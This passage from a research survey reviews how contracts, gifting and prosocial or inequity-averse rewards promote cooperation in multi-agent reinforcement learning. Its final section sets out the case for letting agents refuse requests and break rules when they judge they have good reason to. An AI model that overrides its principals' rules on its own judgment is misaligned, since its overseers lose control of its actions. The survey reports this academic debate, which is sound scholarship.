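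The whole advantage comes from making the offer. If a coin toss decided who proposed, each agent's expected payoff would be −1, though one of them would still get everything in each game. Letting agent 2 make counter-offers would also give it some bargaining power, but the augmented game has only one round of negotiation.

Letting everyone propose is not a simple fix, because the welfare result can fail when there are several proposers, as an example from Christoffersen and colleagues shows. Suppose that both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma write down a contract at the same time, and that it takes effect only if the two versions match. If agent 2 writes "no contract", agent 1's proposal makes no difference, so agent 1 may as well write the same. Both then defect and get −2, and neither could have done better by changing only its own proposal. Even if both want a contract, they may disagree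 on which one, because each prefers the version that gives it 0.

Letting agents commit to payments without anyone else's consent causes other difficulties. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that such one-sided promises can fail to resolve a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that can commit alone may prefer to pay the other to cooperate while it keeps defecting. In the augmented game, it can do this only if the other agent signs.

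### What the agents can refuse

Signing is voluntary in that the proposer does not have to offer a contract and each of the other agents can veto one. The veto protects an agent from ending up worse off than it expects to be without a contract, but it doesn't let the agent leave the game. If Agent 2 in the last example refuses to pay the fee, it will face a partner that defects.

Agents also act voluntarily after signing. Every move in the original game, including defection, is still available, and the contract changes only their payoffs.

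The transfer happens automatically as soon as its conditions are met, and no agent can withhold it, delay it or cancel the contract partway through. Agents in the model therefore cannot break a contract. If an agent defects and pays 1.5, it is still acting within the contract's terms. Under Sandholm and Lesser's leveled commitment contracts, an agent can pay a penalty to be released from the agreement, whereas here the fine covers one defection and the agreement stays in force.

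The designer also decides which agent proposes a contract and which contracts it may choose from. The model assumes that something will carry out the transfers, and it leaves open whether consent at the start is enough to preserve an agent's autonomy later.

### Learning to sign

The theorem describes agents that already know what every contract is worth to them, but learning agents have to find this out by trial and error. This creates a circular problem. A contract benefits the agents only once they have learned to behave well under it, but until it benefits them, they have little reason to sign it and so little chance to learn.

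Christoffersen and colleagues address this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a program trains for many possible weightings of its goals by receiving the current weighting as an input. MOCA adapts this method to train agents for many possible contracts, giving them the current contract as an input.

In the first phase, the training program imposes randomly chosen contracts without negotiation, and the agents learn how to play under each one. In the second phase, their playing policies stay fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents would learn in the first phase to defect when the fine is 0.5 and to cooperate when it is 1.5. In the second phase, the proposer would learn that proposing a fine above 1 brings it −1 instead of −2, and the other agent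 would learn the same about accepting one.

The agents are therefore trained under contracts they never agreed to, and can consent only once negotiation begins. Imposing contracts in this way may matter little in a simulator, but it would be hard to arrange among agents that different firms train separately.

### What the experiments found

Christoffersen and colleagues tested MOCA in five domains with 2, 4 and 8 agents. Two of the domains, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, are games with a single move. In Public Goods, agents contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. The other three, a traffic simulation, Cleanup and Harvest, unfold over time. In Harvest, apples grow back only where agents have left other apples nearby.

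They compared the contracting agents with three alternatives:

- separate training, in which each agent maximises its own reward and has no contracts;
- joint training, in which a single learner controls all the agents and maximises their total reward;
- gifting, in which agents can give each other reward but cannot commit themselves in advance.

Separate training shows how serious the dilemma is. Joint training should in principle show the best achievable result, but it may fall short because a single learner must choose among an enormous number of combinations of actions for eight agents.

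Contracts generally brought higher welfare than separate training or gifting, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the games that unfold over time. They did no better in Public Goods or in Harvest with two agents. Two agents deplete the apples more slowly than eight do, so a contract may have had little to correct in that version.

A failure in Public Goods would be harder to explain, because contracts should work there. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, an agent that contributes gives up 1 and all three players get back 0.5, so contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.5 whatever the others do. A fine of more than 0.5 for not contributing would make all three contribute and raise each player's payoff from 1 to 1.5. If contracts fail to help in such a game, the cause must be the learning or the choice of permitted contracts, rather than the incentives.

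The contracts permitted in these experiments were far narrower than the theorem requires. A designer wrote a simple type of contract for each domain and left the agents to settle the size of the payment. In Harvest, an agent pays the others when it picks an apple with few apples around it. In Cleanup, the others pay an agent for clearing waste. Writing such a contract requires knowing roughly what is going wrong in the game. The experiments are therefore good evidence that learning agents can use a well-chosen contract, but weaker evidence that they could find one without help.

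Group size is another limit, since each additional agent can also veto the contract. Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, leaves larger groups to future work.

### Why gifts are not enough

Gifting looks like a gentler way to achieve the same thing, since agents transfer reward only when they choose to. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced the method and tested it on ten agents in Harvest. Agents could fire one beam that removed other agents for 25 steps and another that split a gift of 1 among all agents within range. In the zero-sum version, the giver lost 1. In two other versions, agents gave from a separate budget and lost no reward.

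Without gifts, the agents stripped the field and earned very little from roughly the 1,500th to the 3,500th training episode. They recovered by learning to shoot each other, which left fewer agents to pick apples. Agents with gift budgets suffered the same collapse, but those with zero-sum gifts avoided it and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

However, they did not do so mainly by rewarding each other for restraint. Lupu and Precup think a large part of the explanation is that learning agents act randomly early in training and so accidentally give gifts that reduce their own reward. An agent can avoid this by removing anyone in front of it, so agents with zero-sum gifts learned to aim the removal beam early, before they needed it to protect the apples. Gifts also seem to have slowed the descent into greed for a while. But agents in every version eventually gave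 almost nothing, and when Lupu and Precup disabled both beams, agents in every version ended up stripping the field.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove why giving dies out in games with a single simultaneous move. If N agents each choose a gift gᵢ along with their ordinary action, agent i's payoff changes by

−gᵢ + (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ gⱼ

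where j runs over the other agents. Agent i controls only the first term, and that term is never positive. Whatever the others do, giving nothing is better than giving something, so agents give nothing in any equilibrium in which they do not randomise, and the equilibria of the original game are unchanged. Mutual defection is still the only one in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Unlike a payment under a contract, a gift does not depend on what the recipient does, so agent 1 cannot use one to make cooperation more attractive to agent 2. The proof does not cover repeated games, where Wang and colleagues note that new equilibria may appear in which an agent's behaviour depends on receiving gifts. Such equilibria would require agents to recognise those that take gifts without returning them, and the agents in Lupu and Precup's version of Harvest could not tell each other apart.

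Gifts are more useful in the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium and the difficulty is reaching it. In Wang and colleagues' version, each agent gets 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and loses 2, 6 or 10 for hunting alone, depending on the game's level of risk. Selfish learners often settle for foraging. When they could give gifts during training, they more often learned to hunt together, and then stopped giving.

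### Contracts over single actions

Binding agreements between learning agents also predate Christoffersen and colleagues' work. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied a three-player game in which each player starts with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it. Ordinary learners soon throw everything away and get a third each. Two players could get half each by swapping chips, but each would do better by taking the other's chip and giving nothing back.

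Hughes and colleagues added a channel for contracts. At every step, each player can name a partner, an action it requests and an action it promises in return. If two offers match, the environment allows both players only the actions they promised. Two players with access to contracts learned to swap chips and consistently shut out a third without access. When all three had access, they competed to be one of the pair.

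Hughes and colleagues considered blocking actions heavy-handed, so they tried a second version in which players had six steps to keep a promise and received a penalty of 1 if they failed. Untrained players broke promises at random, so they learned that signing led to penalties and stopped signing before they had learned to keep their promises. This is a version of the problem that MOCA addresses. Hughes and colleagues solved it by forcing players to make a randomly chosen offer with a probability of at least one half at each step of training. The players first signed contracts to throw chips away, and only later contracts to swap them. They swapped less than under binding contracts, probably because they still broke some of their promises.

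Each of these contracts covers only one action by each of two players, so they would be a poor fit for Cleanup, where cooperation requires a whole policy. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing on individual actions is probably too detailed for larger environments. Their contracts also include no payments, so a player that wants help must have a useful action to offer in exchange, which is the weakness Kraus found in barter.

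The alliances do not raise total welfare either, because the prize is always 1. When two players get half each, the third gets nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this by requiring every player to sign, so the third can veto any contract that would harm it.

### How later work extended the result

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, relaxes two of the theorem's conditions. It shows that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare even when the set is not rich enough to guarantee the best outcome, and even when agents see only part of the state. A designer can therefore add contracts to the list without worrying that selfish agents will use them to make things worse overall. However, a longer list gives the agents more to explore before they find a good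 contract.

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the designer's list with learning. A principal outside the game learns when to pay the agents and how much, aiming to raise welfare at the lowest cost. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as one of the other colour, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal learned payments that led them to do so, and welfare was significantly higher than under a simpler payment rule that cost the same. Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts inspired the simpler rule, but it was a subsidy from outside the game rather than a zero-sum contract between the agents. The comparison therefore favours learned conditions over hand-written ones, but it does not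 show that subsidies are better than contracts.

Contracts between agents avoid the expense of subsidies. Ivanov and colleagues adopt limited liability, a standard rule in economics under which the principal can pay agents but never fine them. To keep both agents cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a principal would have to pay each at least 1, the amount each could gain by defecting. It would spend at least 2 to raise welfare by 2. A zero-sum fine achieves the same at no cost, but only if the agents agree that they can be fined.

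Later studies use language models instead of purpose-built learners. Tewolde and colleagues tested four mechanisms and found contracts and mediation the most effective. In mediation, agents hand their decision to a trusted third party. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), the agents negotiate the terms of their contracts in conversation instead of choosing from a designer's list. A program turns some of these agreements into structured terms and enforces them. In other cases, the conversation itself is the contract, and a judge interprets it when it is carried out.

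## The case for agents that care about each other's outcomes

Agents whose objectives include each other's outcomes can cooperate without a contract, because each counts the harm its defection would do to others as its own loss. Huang and colleagues accept that good rules are necessary but argue that designers must also build prosocial agents, which have an intrinsic motive to benefit others.

This section covers only intrinsic motives that make other agents' outcomes matter to an agent. AI research often uses "intrinsic" differently. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something for its own sake and not for an outside reward. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines an intrinsic reward as one that comes from the agent itself instead of its environment. Many discussions of such rewards concern curiosity,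 where a program earns a bonus for exploring, but a curious agent may still be indifferent to everyone else. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) contrasts that research with its own work on motives to look after another agent.

### How much an agent has to care

Huang and colleagues express an agent's concern for others as a single number, the prosocial weight λ. The agent chooses the action that maximises

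V = own payoff + λ × welfare

where welfare includes the agent's own payoff. With λ = 0 the agent is self-interested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. V then works out as follows.

| | V from cooperating | V from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **The other agent cooperates** | −1 − 2λ | 0 − 3λ |
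| **The other agent defects** | −3 − 3λ | −2 − 4λ |

In both rows, the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when λ = 1. When λ is greater than 1, cooperation strictly dominates. With λ = 2, for example, cooperating gives −5 instead of −6 against a cooperator, and −9 instead of −10 against a defector.

The threshold is 1 because a defector gains 1 and its partner loses 2. An agent with λ = 1 counts its own payoff twice, once directly and once as part of welfare, and its partner's payoff once. It therefore cares half as much about its partner as about itself, which is just enough to offset the gain from defecting when the partner's loss is twice that gain. However large λ becomes, the partner's weight in V never exceeds the agent's own.

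Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, generalise this threshold. A game's selfishness level is the smallest λ at which an outcome with the highest possible welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium. To find it in a game with one best outcome, they look at every way in which a single agent could profit by departing from that outcome, and calculate

appeal factor = the agent's gain ÷ the loss of welfare

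The selfishness level is the largest of these ratios. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, does not change it, so it does not depend on the size of the stakes.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with n players, where each cooperator gives up c to give every other player b, the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). The two-player game above has b = 2 and c = 1, which gives 1. With five players the level falls to 1/7, because each act of cooperation helps four others. In a public goods game, the level rises with the number of players. If a central pot multiplies contributions by m and n players share the result, the level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1). With m = 1.5, it is 1 for three players and 1.9 for thirty, because a contributor in a larger group gets back less of what it puts in.

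The level can also be infinite, as Apt and Schäfer show for a tragedy of the commons, in which agents choose how much of a shared resource to use. Suppose two agents take x₁ and x₂, and each earns the amount it takes times (1 − x₁ − x₂). Welfare is highest when they take 1/2 in total. An agent that then takes slightly more gains a little and lowers welfare by much less, and the ratio of its gain to the welfare loss grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks. So no finite λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium. Concern for others still helps by bringing the total closer to 1/2. Self-interested agents take 2/3 in total, agents with λ = 1 take 4/7, and agents with λ = 10 take about 0.51.

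This approach appeals to designers because they can set how much an agent cares about others' outcomes. Huang and colleagues suggest calculating the minimum weight, λ, that a given interaction requires. They also prove that increasing this weight cannot disrupt an equilibrium that already has the highest possible welfare. An agent that departs from such an equilibrium can raise neither its own payoff nor welfare, so no value of λ gives it a reason to depart.

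### Making cooperation less risky

A low selfishness level guarantees that one equilibrium is good, but the agents may settle on another. The Stag Hunt has a level of 0, yet self-interested learners often end up foraging.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give each of two agents the objective

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

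where Rᵢ is its own reward and Rⱼ its partner's. An agent with α = 0.5 weighs the two equally. In terms of the prosocial weight, λ = 1 corresponds to α = 1/3, and α approaches 0.5 as λ grows.

Suppose that each agent gets 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and loses 2 for hunting alone. A self-interested agent will hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to do so. An agent with α = 0.5, which gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own, needs a likelihood of only 37.5 per cent. Foraging is risky for this agent because it might leave its partner to hunt alone. Agents that revise their expectations after each round are therefore more likely to end up hunting if they care about each other's payoffs, since they can do so even when they start with more doubt about each other.

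Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either agent prosocial enough leads both to hunt. Even a selfish principal therefore has a reason to deploy a prosocial agent, because the agent earns 2 instead of 1 once its partner has also learned to hunt. In their experiments with this simple game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed success.

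The effect depended heavily on the game. With five agents, a single prosocial one made a large difference at the centre of a star, where each of the others played only with it, but had little influence when all five played each other. In a "weak-link" game, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. One prosocial agent also made little difference on a grid where the stag chases the nearest agent. Two agents moving at random seldom reach the stag together, and concern for a partner does not help an agent discover how to hunt.

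Peysakhovich and Lerer also acknowledge drawbacks. Rewards that include a partner's results vary more, which can slow learning, and the partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. They advise against α close to 1, since a nearly selfless agent may hurt itself more than it helps its partner. If α is at most 0.5, the agent accepts a loss only when the pair's total reward rises.

### Guilt and envy

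An agent can also care about how its own results compare with others'. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model of inequity aversion from economics. With N agents, agent i's objective is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (A/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (B/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where r is reward and j runs over the other agents. A sets how much the agent dislikes earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. B sets how much it dislikes earning more, which they call guilt.

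In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lone defector ends up 3 ahead of its victim, so guilt reduces its utility from 0 to −3B. If B is above 1/3, an agent does better to cooperate with a cooperator, but it still does better to defect against a defector, whatever B is. Guilt therefore turns the game into a kind of Stag Hunt, whereas a prosocial weight above 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does.

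In games that unfold over time, agents seldom earn rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues had them compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. When five guilty agents played Cleanup together, two of them regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than ordinary learners did. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because disliking others' success does not make cleaning more attractive.

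In Harvest, however, where agents must leave some apples unpicked, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing. It punished agents that picked too much with a beam that reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The lost reward went to nobody, unlike the fines in Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts, and the punishments destroyed a large part of what the group had earned.

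Envy makes an agent care about other agents' outcomes without motivating it to improve them. Hughes and colleagues showed this by placing two agents in separate rooms and giving the one with fewer apples a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it although they gained nothing. In a similar test, guilty agents gave away their own apples.

These motives also helped agents learn. Guilt takes effect as soon as an agent gets ahead of the others, long before cleaning the river brings any reward. When Hughes and colleagues delayed this signal, guilt no longer gave agents an advantage in Cleanup. Even agents with suitable long-term incentives may need such an early signal to discover them. However, guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it, because other agents could easily exploit the guilty ones.

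### Preferring a particular division of rewards

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferred balance between their own outcome and other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If r̄ is the average reward of the other agents, the current angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

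It is 0° when agent i has all the reward, 45° when its reward equals the others' average, and 90° when the others have everything. An agent with a preferred angle θ* maximises

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|

where w sets the strength of the preference. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate patches and an emptied patch never recovers. In uniform populations every agent had the same preferred angle. In mixed populations the angles varied around an average. The table gives some of the average group rewards.

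| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In Cleanup, agents with a preference for equal shares did little better than selfish ones. This may be partly because the angle in the formula measures how agents divide the reward, not how large it is. Five agents that earn 1 each satisfy a preference for 45° as fully as five that earn 100 each. McKee and colleagues also chose the value of w that worked best in altruistic populations, which may have put the other populations at a disadvantage.

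They conclude that diversity helps agents learn policies that work with a wider range of partners. Its effect on group reward is harder to judge, because the best Cleanup result came from a mixed population averaging 75° and they tested no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, the only average they tested with both kinds of population, diversity made little difference. Rewards were also unequal in the uniform altruistic populations, where a small proportion of the agents received most of the reward.

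Some intrinsic rewards promote cooperation without direct concern for others. Jaques and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for strongly influencing other agents, which Orzan and colleagues describe as a way to improve communication in social dilemmas. An agent can influence another by blocking its path as well as by helping it, so whether this reward benefits others depends on the kinds of influence a game allows.

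In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos, García and colleagues instead rewarded an agent for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that reward is −1 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so cooperation becomes the better choice if the agent gives this imagined result more weight than its real payoff. Ordinary learners mostly failed to cooperate under a reputation system, but cooperation became stable when the researchers combined this reward with some agents that followed a fixed cooperative rule. Orzan and colleagues found that the reward also increased cooperation when agents were unsure how far their interests conflicted. However, the reward doesn't depend on the agent's partner, so it gives the agent no reason to care what happens to that partner.

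### Seeing a need and being affected by it

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether an agent starts helping others once it understands what they need, using a task modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, cannot reach the food and takes no actions. Each has an energy level of High or Low. At every step, a High level has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until that agent gets food. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass food, which restores the Partner's. The episode ends if either agent stays at Low for ten steps in a row.

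The Possessor's objective comes from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their bodies within a range they can survive in. It has a "drive", D, that measures how far it is from its desired state, and it earns reward when the drive falls. Its drive is about 0.05 at High and 3.0 at Low. If only its own drive counts, eating is always the better choice, because passing food leaves it exposed to running low. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man coupled the agents by changing the Possessor's drive to

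D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The Possessor then cares about the Partner half as much as about itself, the same proportion as in a two-player game with λ = 1. Yoshida and Man trained it 20 times in each condition.

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy? | Coupled to the Partner? | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short |
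| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | It passed food often, including when the Partner did not need it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | It passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low |

The Possessor helped when the Partner's hunger affected it, but not when it could only see that the Partner was hungry. The lack of help in the second case follows almost directly from the design, since an agent that maximises reward has no use for information that doesn't affect its reward. It is still informative because it separates perceiving another's state from being affected by it, two abilities that usually go together in people. Once the Possessor had a reason to help, knowing the Partner's state made its help more efficient.

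The pattern held when agents had to move about. In one task, the Possessor fetched food from one end of a corridor and carried it to a Partner trapped at the other. In another, both agents roamed a field and occasionally had accidents that left them unable to move. Coupled agents learned to bring food to an injured partner, but uncoupled agents did not, even though either agent might later need rescue.

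In these tasks the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then had the Possessor infer that level from an "expression", a set of five numbers that each agent displayed. The Possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to the Partner's. Coupled agents again learned to help, and pairs in the corridor survived several times longer than with cognitive empathy alone. Coupling also prolonged survival when the Possessor had never learned to read expressions and its estimates were arbitrary, which Yoshida and Man say needs further study. The method relies on both agents expressing the same state in the same way, which agents from different designers may not do.

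Yoshida and Man tried only one coupling weight, so their results do not indicate how much concern the task requires. The results do show that a designer who wants agents to help has to change what the agents pursue, and that better perception of others will not make them help.

### Prosocial training in recent systems

Better reasoning does not seem to give agents the missing motive either, and in language models it may even reduce cooperation. Tewolde cites an observation by Li and Shirado (2025) that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas.

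Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that even an extremely capable problem-solver is unlikely to be cooperative if developers train it the way they train most AI. Most training treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, which a system learns to use for its own task. Once deployed, the system changes the world, including how others behave, so what it learned from past data no longer fits. Trivedi and colleagues criticize this whole approach to training and do not single out any one motive as the solution.

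A developer can fine-tune a language model, which means training it further towards a particular kind of behaviour. Tewolde mentions work by Tennant and colleagues (2025) on fine-tuning models towards moral decisions, and accepts that this can help when developers and users choose to adopt it. In principle, V could serve as the reward in such training, much as inequity aversion did for the agents in Cleanup. Huang and colleagues did not test this. They report that prosocial language models did better than selfish ones, but *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) points out that they made the models prosocial by adding an instruction to maximise group welfare. Their experiments therefore do not show whether training can produce a concern for others that persists without the instruction.

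Work on smaller learning agents has moved towards practical uses. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) studied agents that schedule household appliances when electricity costs more at busy times. They added an intrinsic reward that an agent receives only if it has cooperated and both its own costs and the population's costs are below average. Calculating this reward requires only public information about prices and total demand. Because an agent must do well to earn the reward, it learns to take turns with others instead of always giving way. Households that adopted such agents were at no built-in disadvantage, although in some settings those that did not adopt them gained more.

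### When altruism lowers welfare

Concern for others can also make a group worse off. Suppose two drivers each choose between the same two roads, and the road nearer to one driver is farther from the other. A road takes 1 unit of time if one driver uses it and 2 if both do. Reaching the far road adds 1.5 units. The table shows each driver's time, with driver 1's first.

| | Driver 2 takes near road | Driver 2 takes far road |
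|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 takes near road** | 1, 1 | 2, 3.5 |
| **Driver 1 takes far road** | 3.5, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

A self-interested driver always prefers the near road, so both take it and the total is 2. Now suppose both drivers care only about the total and are on their far roads, for a total of 5. If one switches, it saves 0.5 but delays the other by 1, so the total rises to 5.5. Neither will switch alone, although switching together would lower the total to 2. A selfish driver would switch, and the other would then follow. The drivers can get stuck like this once the prosocial weight λ reaches 1, the same value at which cooperation becomes a best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

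This is a congestion game, in which the cost of using something rises with the number of users. Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) worked out how bad equilibria can be when costs rise in a straight line. According to *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), which extends their result, the total cost in the worst equilibrium is at most

(5 + 4a)/(2 + a)

times the lowest possible total. Here a runs from 0 for selfish agents to 1 for agents that count only the total. The limit therefore rises from 2.5 to 3 as agents become more altruistic, and some games reach it. The two drivers do so if the far road adds 2 instead of 1.5, because they can then get stuck at a total of 6 when 2 is possible.

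These figures are for the worst equilibrium. For the best equilibrium, Apt and Schäfer report a limit of 2/(1 + a), which falls from 2 to 1 as altruism increases. Altruism thus makes the best outcome easier to sustain, but it can also keep agents in a bad outcome that selfish agents would have left.

Huang and colleagues reply that congestion games are not social dilemmas. Their definition of a dilemma requires that cooperating raise welfare whatever the others do. In a congestion game, no action is always the cooperative one, because the best action depends on what others do. For example, a driver who takes the near road lowers the total if the other driver takes it too, and raises it otherwise. The drivers also have no dilemma to solve, since self-interest already leads them to the best outcome.

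The reply defends the claim that concern for others helps in social dilemmas, but real agents will also face other situations. In an example from Perera and colleagues, two households run an appliance at the same preferred time, at a cost of $500 each. If one moves to another time, its cost rises to $550, including the inconvenience, and the other's falls to $250. A purely self-interested household would not move, but one with λ above 0.25 would, because its own cost rises by $50 while the total falls by $200. If both move, however, they again run the appliance at the same time, now a less convenient one, and the cost is $800 each. Perera and colleagues call this a social dilemma, though it does not meet Huang and colleagues' definition. Concern for others can help here, but the households also need a way to decide who moves.

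Adding altruistic drivers to a selfish population can also make congestion worse in some road networks, as Hill and Brown (2024) note in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*. They looked for conditions that guarantee altruists reduce congestion, focusing on networks made by joining routes end to end or side by side. Whether altruism helps can therefore depend on how the roads connect as well as on how altruistic the drivers are.

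## The case for leaving agents free to refuse and to break rules

A designer can decide in advance how much an agent will give up for others by setting its prosocial weight, or decide what happens whenever an agent defects by building enforcement into the environment. Other researchers, many of them working on multi-agent systems in the 1990s and 2000s, wanted to leave more of these decisions to the agents. They also wanted agents to cooperate, but thought an agent should be able to turn down a request and, with a good enough reason, break a rule.

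There are practical reasons to let agents refuse requests and break rules. An agent usually works for somebody, and if it did whatever other agents asked, it would soon be serving their principals instead of its own. It may also know something about its situation that the author of a rule did not foresee.

### Autonomy from whom, and in what

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) describes autonomy as a relation, so one has to specify from whom an agent is autonomous and in what matter. For example, the software that drives a firm's delivery van may be autonomous from other firms' vans but not from its owner, and it may be free to choose its route but not when to recharge. It can also be autonomous from its surroundings, if what it perceives does not determine its response.

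Castelfranchi distinguishes two ways an agent can be autonomous from other agents. A van has executive autonomy if its owner gives it an address and lets it work out how to get there. It has motivational autonomy if it can also choose which deliveries to take on. Smith's contractors in the Contract Net had plenty of executive autonomy but little motivational autonomy once they had won a contract.

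To protect motivational autonomy, Castelfranchi places a "double filter" between an agent and anyone who wants to influence it. Suppose another firm's van breaks down and asks ours to take a parcel of medicine to a hospital, promising to pay.

The first filter controls beliefs. Our van checks whether a message is relevant and credible before believing it. It also knows its own mind, which Castelfranchi calls introspective competence, so another van cannot convince it that it wants something just by saying so. Promises and threats do not work at this stage. For example, the other van can pay ours to drive down a road but not to believe that the road is clear. Castelfranchi calls this the Pascal law, presumably after Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet.

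The second filter controls goals. Our van adopts the other van's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has, such as earning money for its owner. Other agents can therefore change its goals only indirectly, by changing its beliefs about what would serve the goals it already has. The offer of payment passes both filters only if the van believes the money will come and wants money.

An enforceable contract helps with the first filter by making a promise of payment credible. It doesn't affect the second, because the agent still signs only if the terms serve its own goals. A designer can change what passes the second filter by giving the agent an intrinsic motive.

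Castelfranchi calls this kind of goal adoption self-interested, but the agent need not be selfish. If one of the van's own goals is that other people do well, it has enough reason to help when the hospital needs medicine. The rule excludes only help that serves none of the agent's own goals.

### Independence, or goals of one's own

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, found that researchers use the word "autonomy" in two ways. Some mean independence, which comes in degrees. In one scheme they describe, an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, an agent that shares decisions has less autonomy the more others take part, and an agent that only follows orders has none. An owner can adjust an agent's autonomy, much as an employer gives a new employee more freedom as trust grows. It is hard to know when to adjust it, and whether the owner or the agent should decide.

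Luck and colleagues prefer to define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals from motivations, the definition that d'Inverno and Luck applied to the Contract Net. A motivation is a lasting desire or preference, such as hunger or greed, that does not specify a particular outcome. Greed, for example, might lead to the goal of robbing a bank. In a program, a motivation has a kind, a numerical strength and a marker for whether the strength is fixed or can vary. A van's motivation to stay charged might grow stronger as its battery runs down, until the strength passes a threshold and the van adopts the goal of finding a charger.

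An agent either generates goals in this way or does not, so autonomy in this sense has no degrees. A van that needs help to lift a crate depends on its helper but remains autonomous, because lifting the crate was its own goal. Luck and colleagues use "agent" broadly enough to include a knife while it cuts somebody's steak. The knife serves a goal but has no motivations, so it cannot be autonomous.

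An autonomous agent helps another only if doing so serves one of its own motivations, so others have to persuade it. It can also choose to obey someone else without losing its autonomy, as people do when they defer to an expert.

That last point makes the definition a poor measure of how much autonomy an agent loses by cooperating. An agent that signed away every later decision would still count as autonomous, as long as signing was its own idea. On the independence view, that agent does lose autonomy, but the most autonomous agent is one that works alone, however little it can achieve. Neither view settles who should choose an agent's motivations. Luck and colleagues say that nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, yet they suggest that designers guide agents by building in suitable motivations. So a designer could make an agent prosocial without reducing its autonomy as they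 define it. They also warn that agents that set their own goals would be very dangerous in some roles, such as controlling missiles.

### How a motivated agent decides whether to help

Agents that can refuse need a way to decide whether to help, and agents that ask for help need to plan for refusal. *Motivated Cooperation in Autonomous Agents* (Griffiths, 2000) provides a framework for both. Early work on groups of programs often assumed that agents had no conflicting goals and so helped whenever asked, which critics called the benevolent agent assumption. Griffiths rejects this assumption and treats agents as self-interested.

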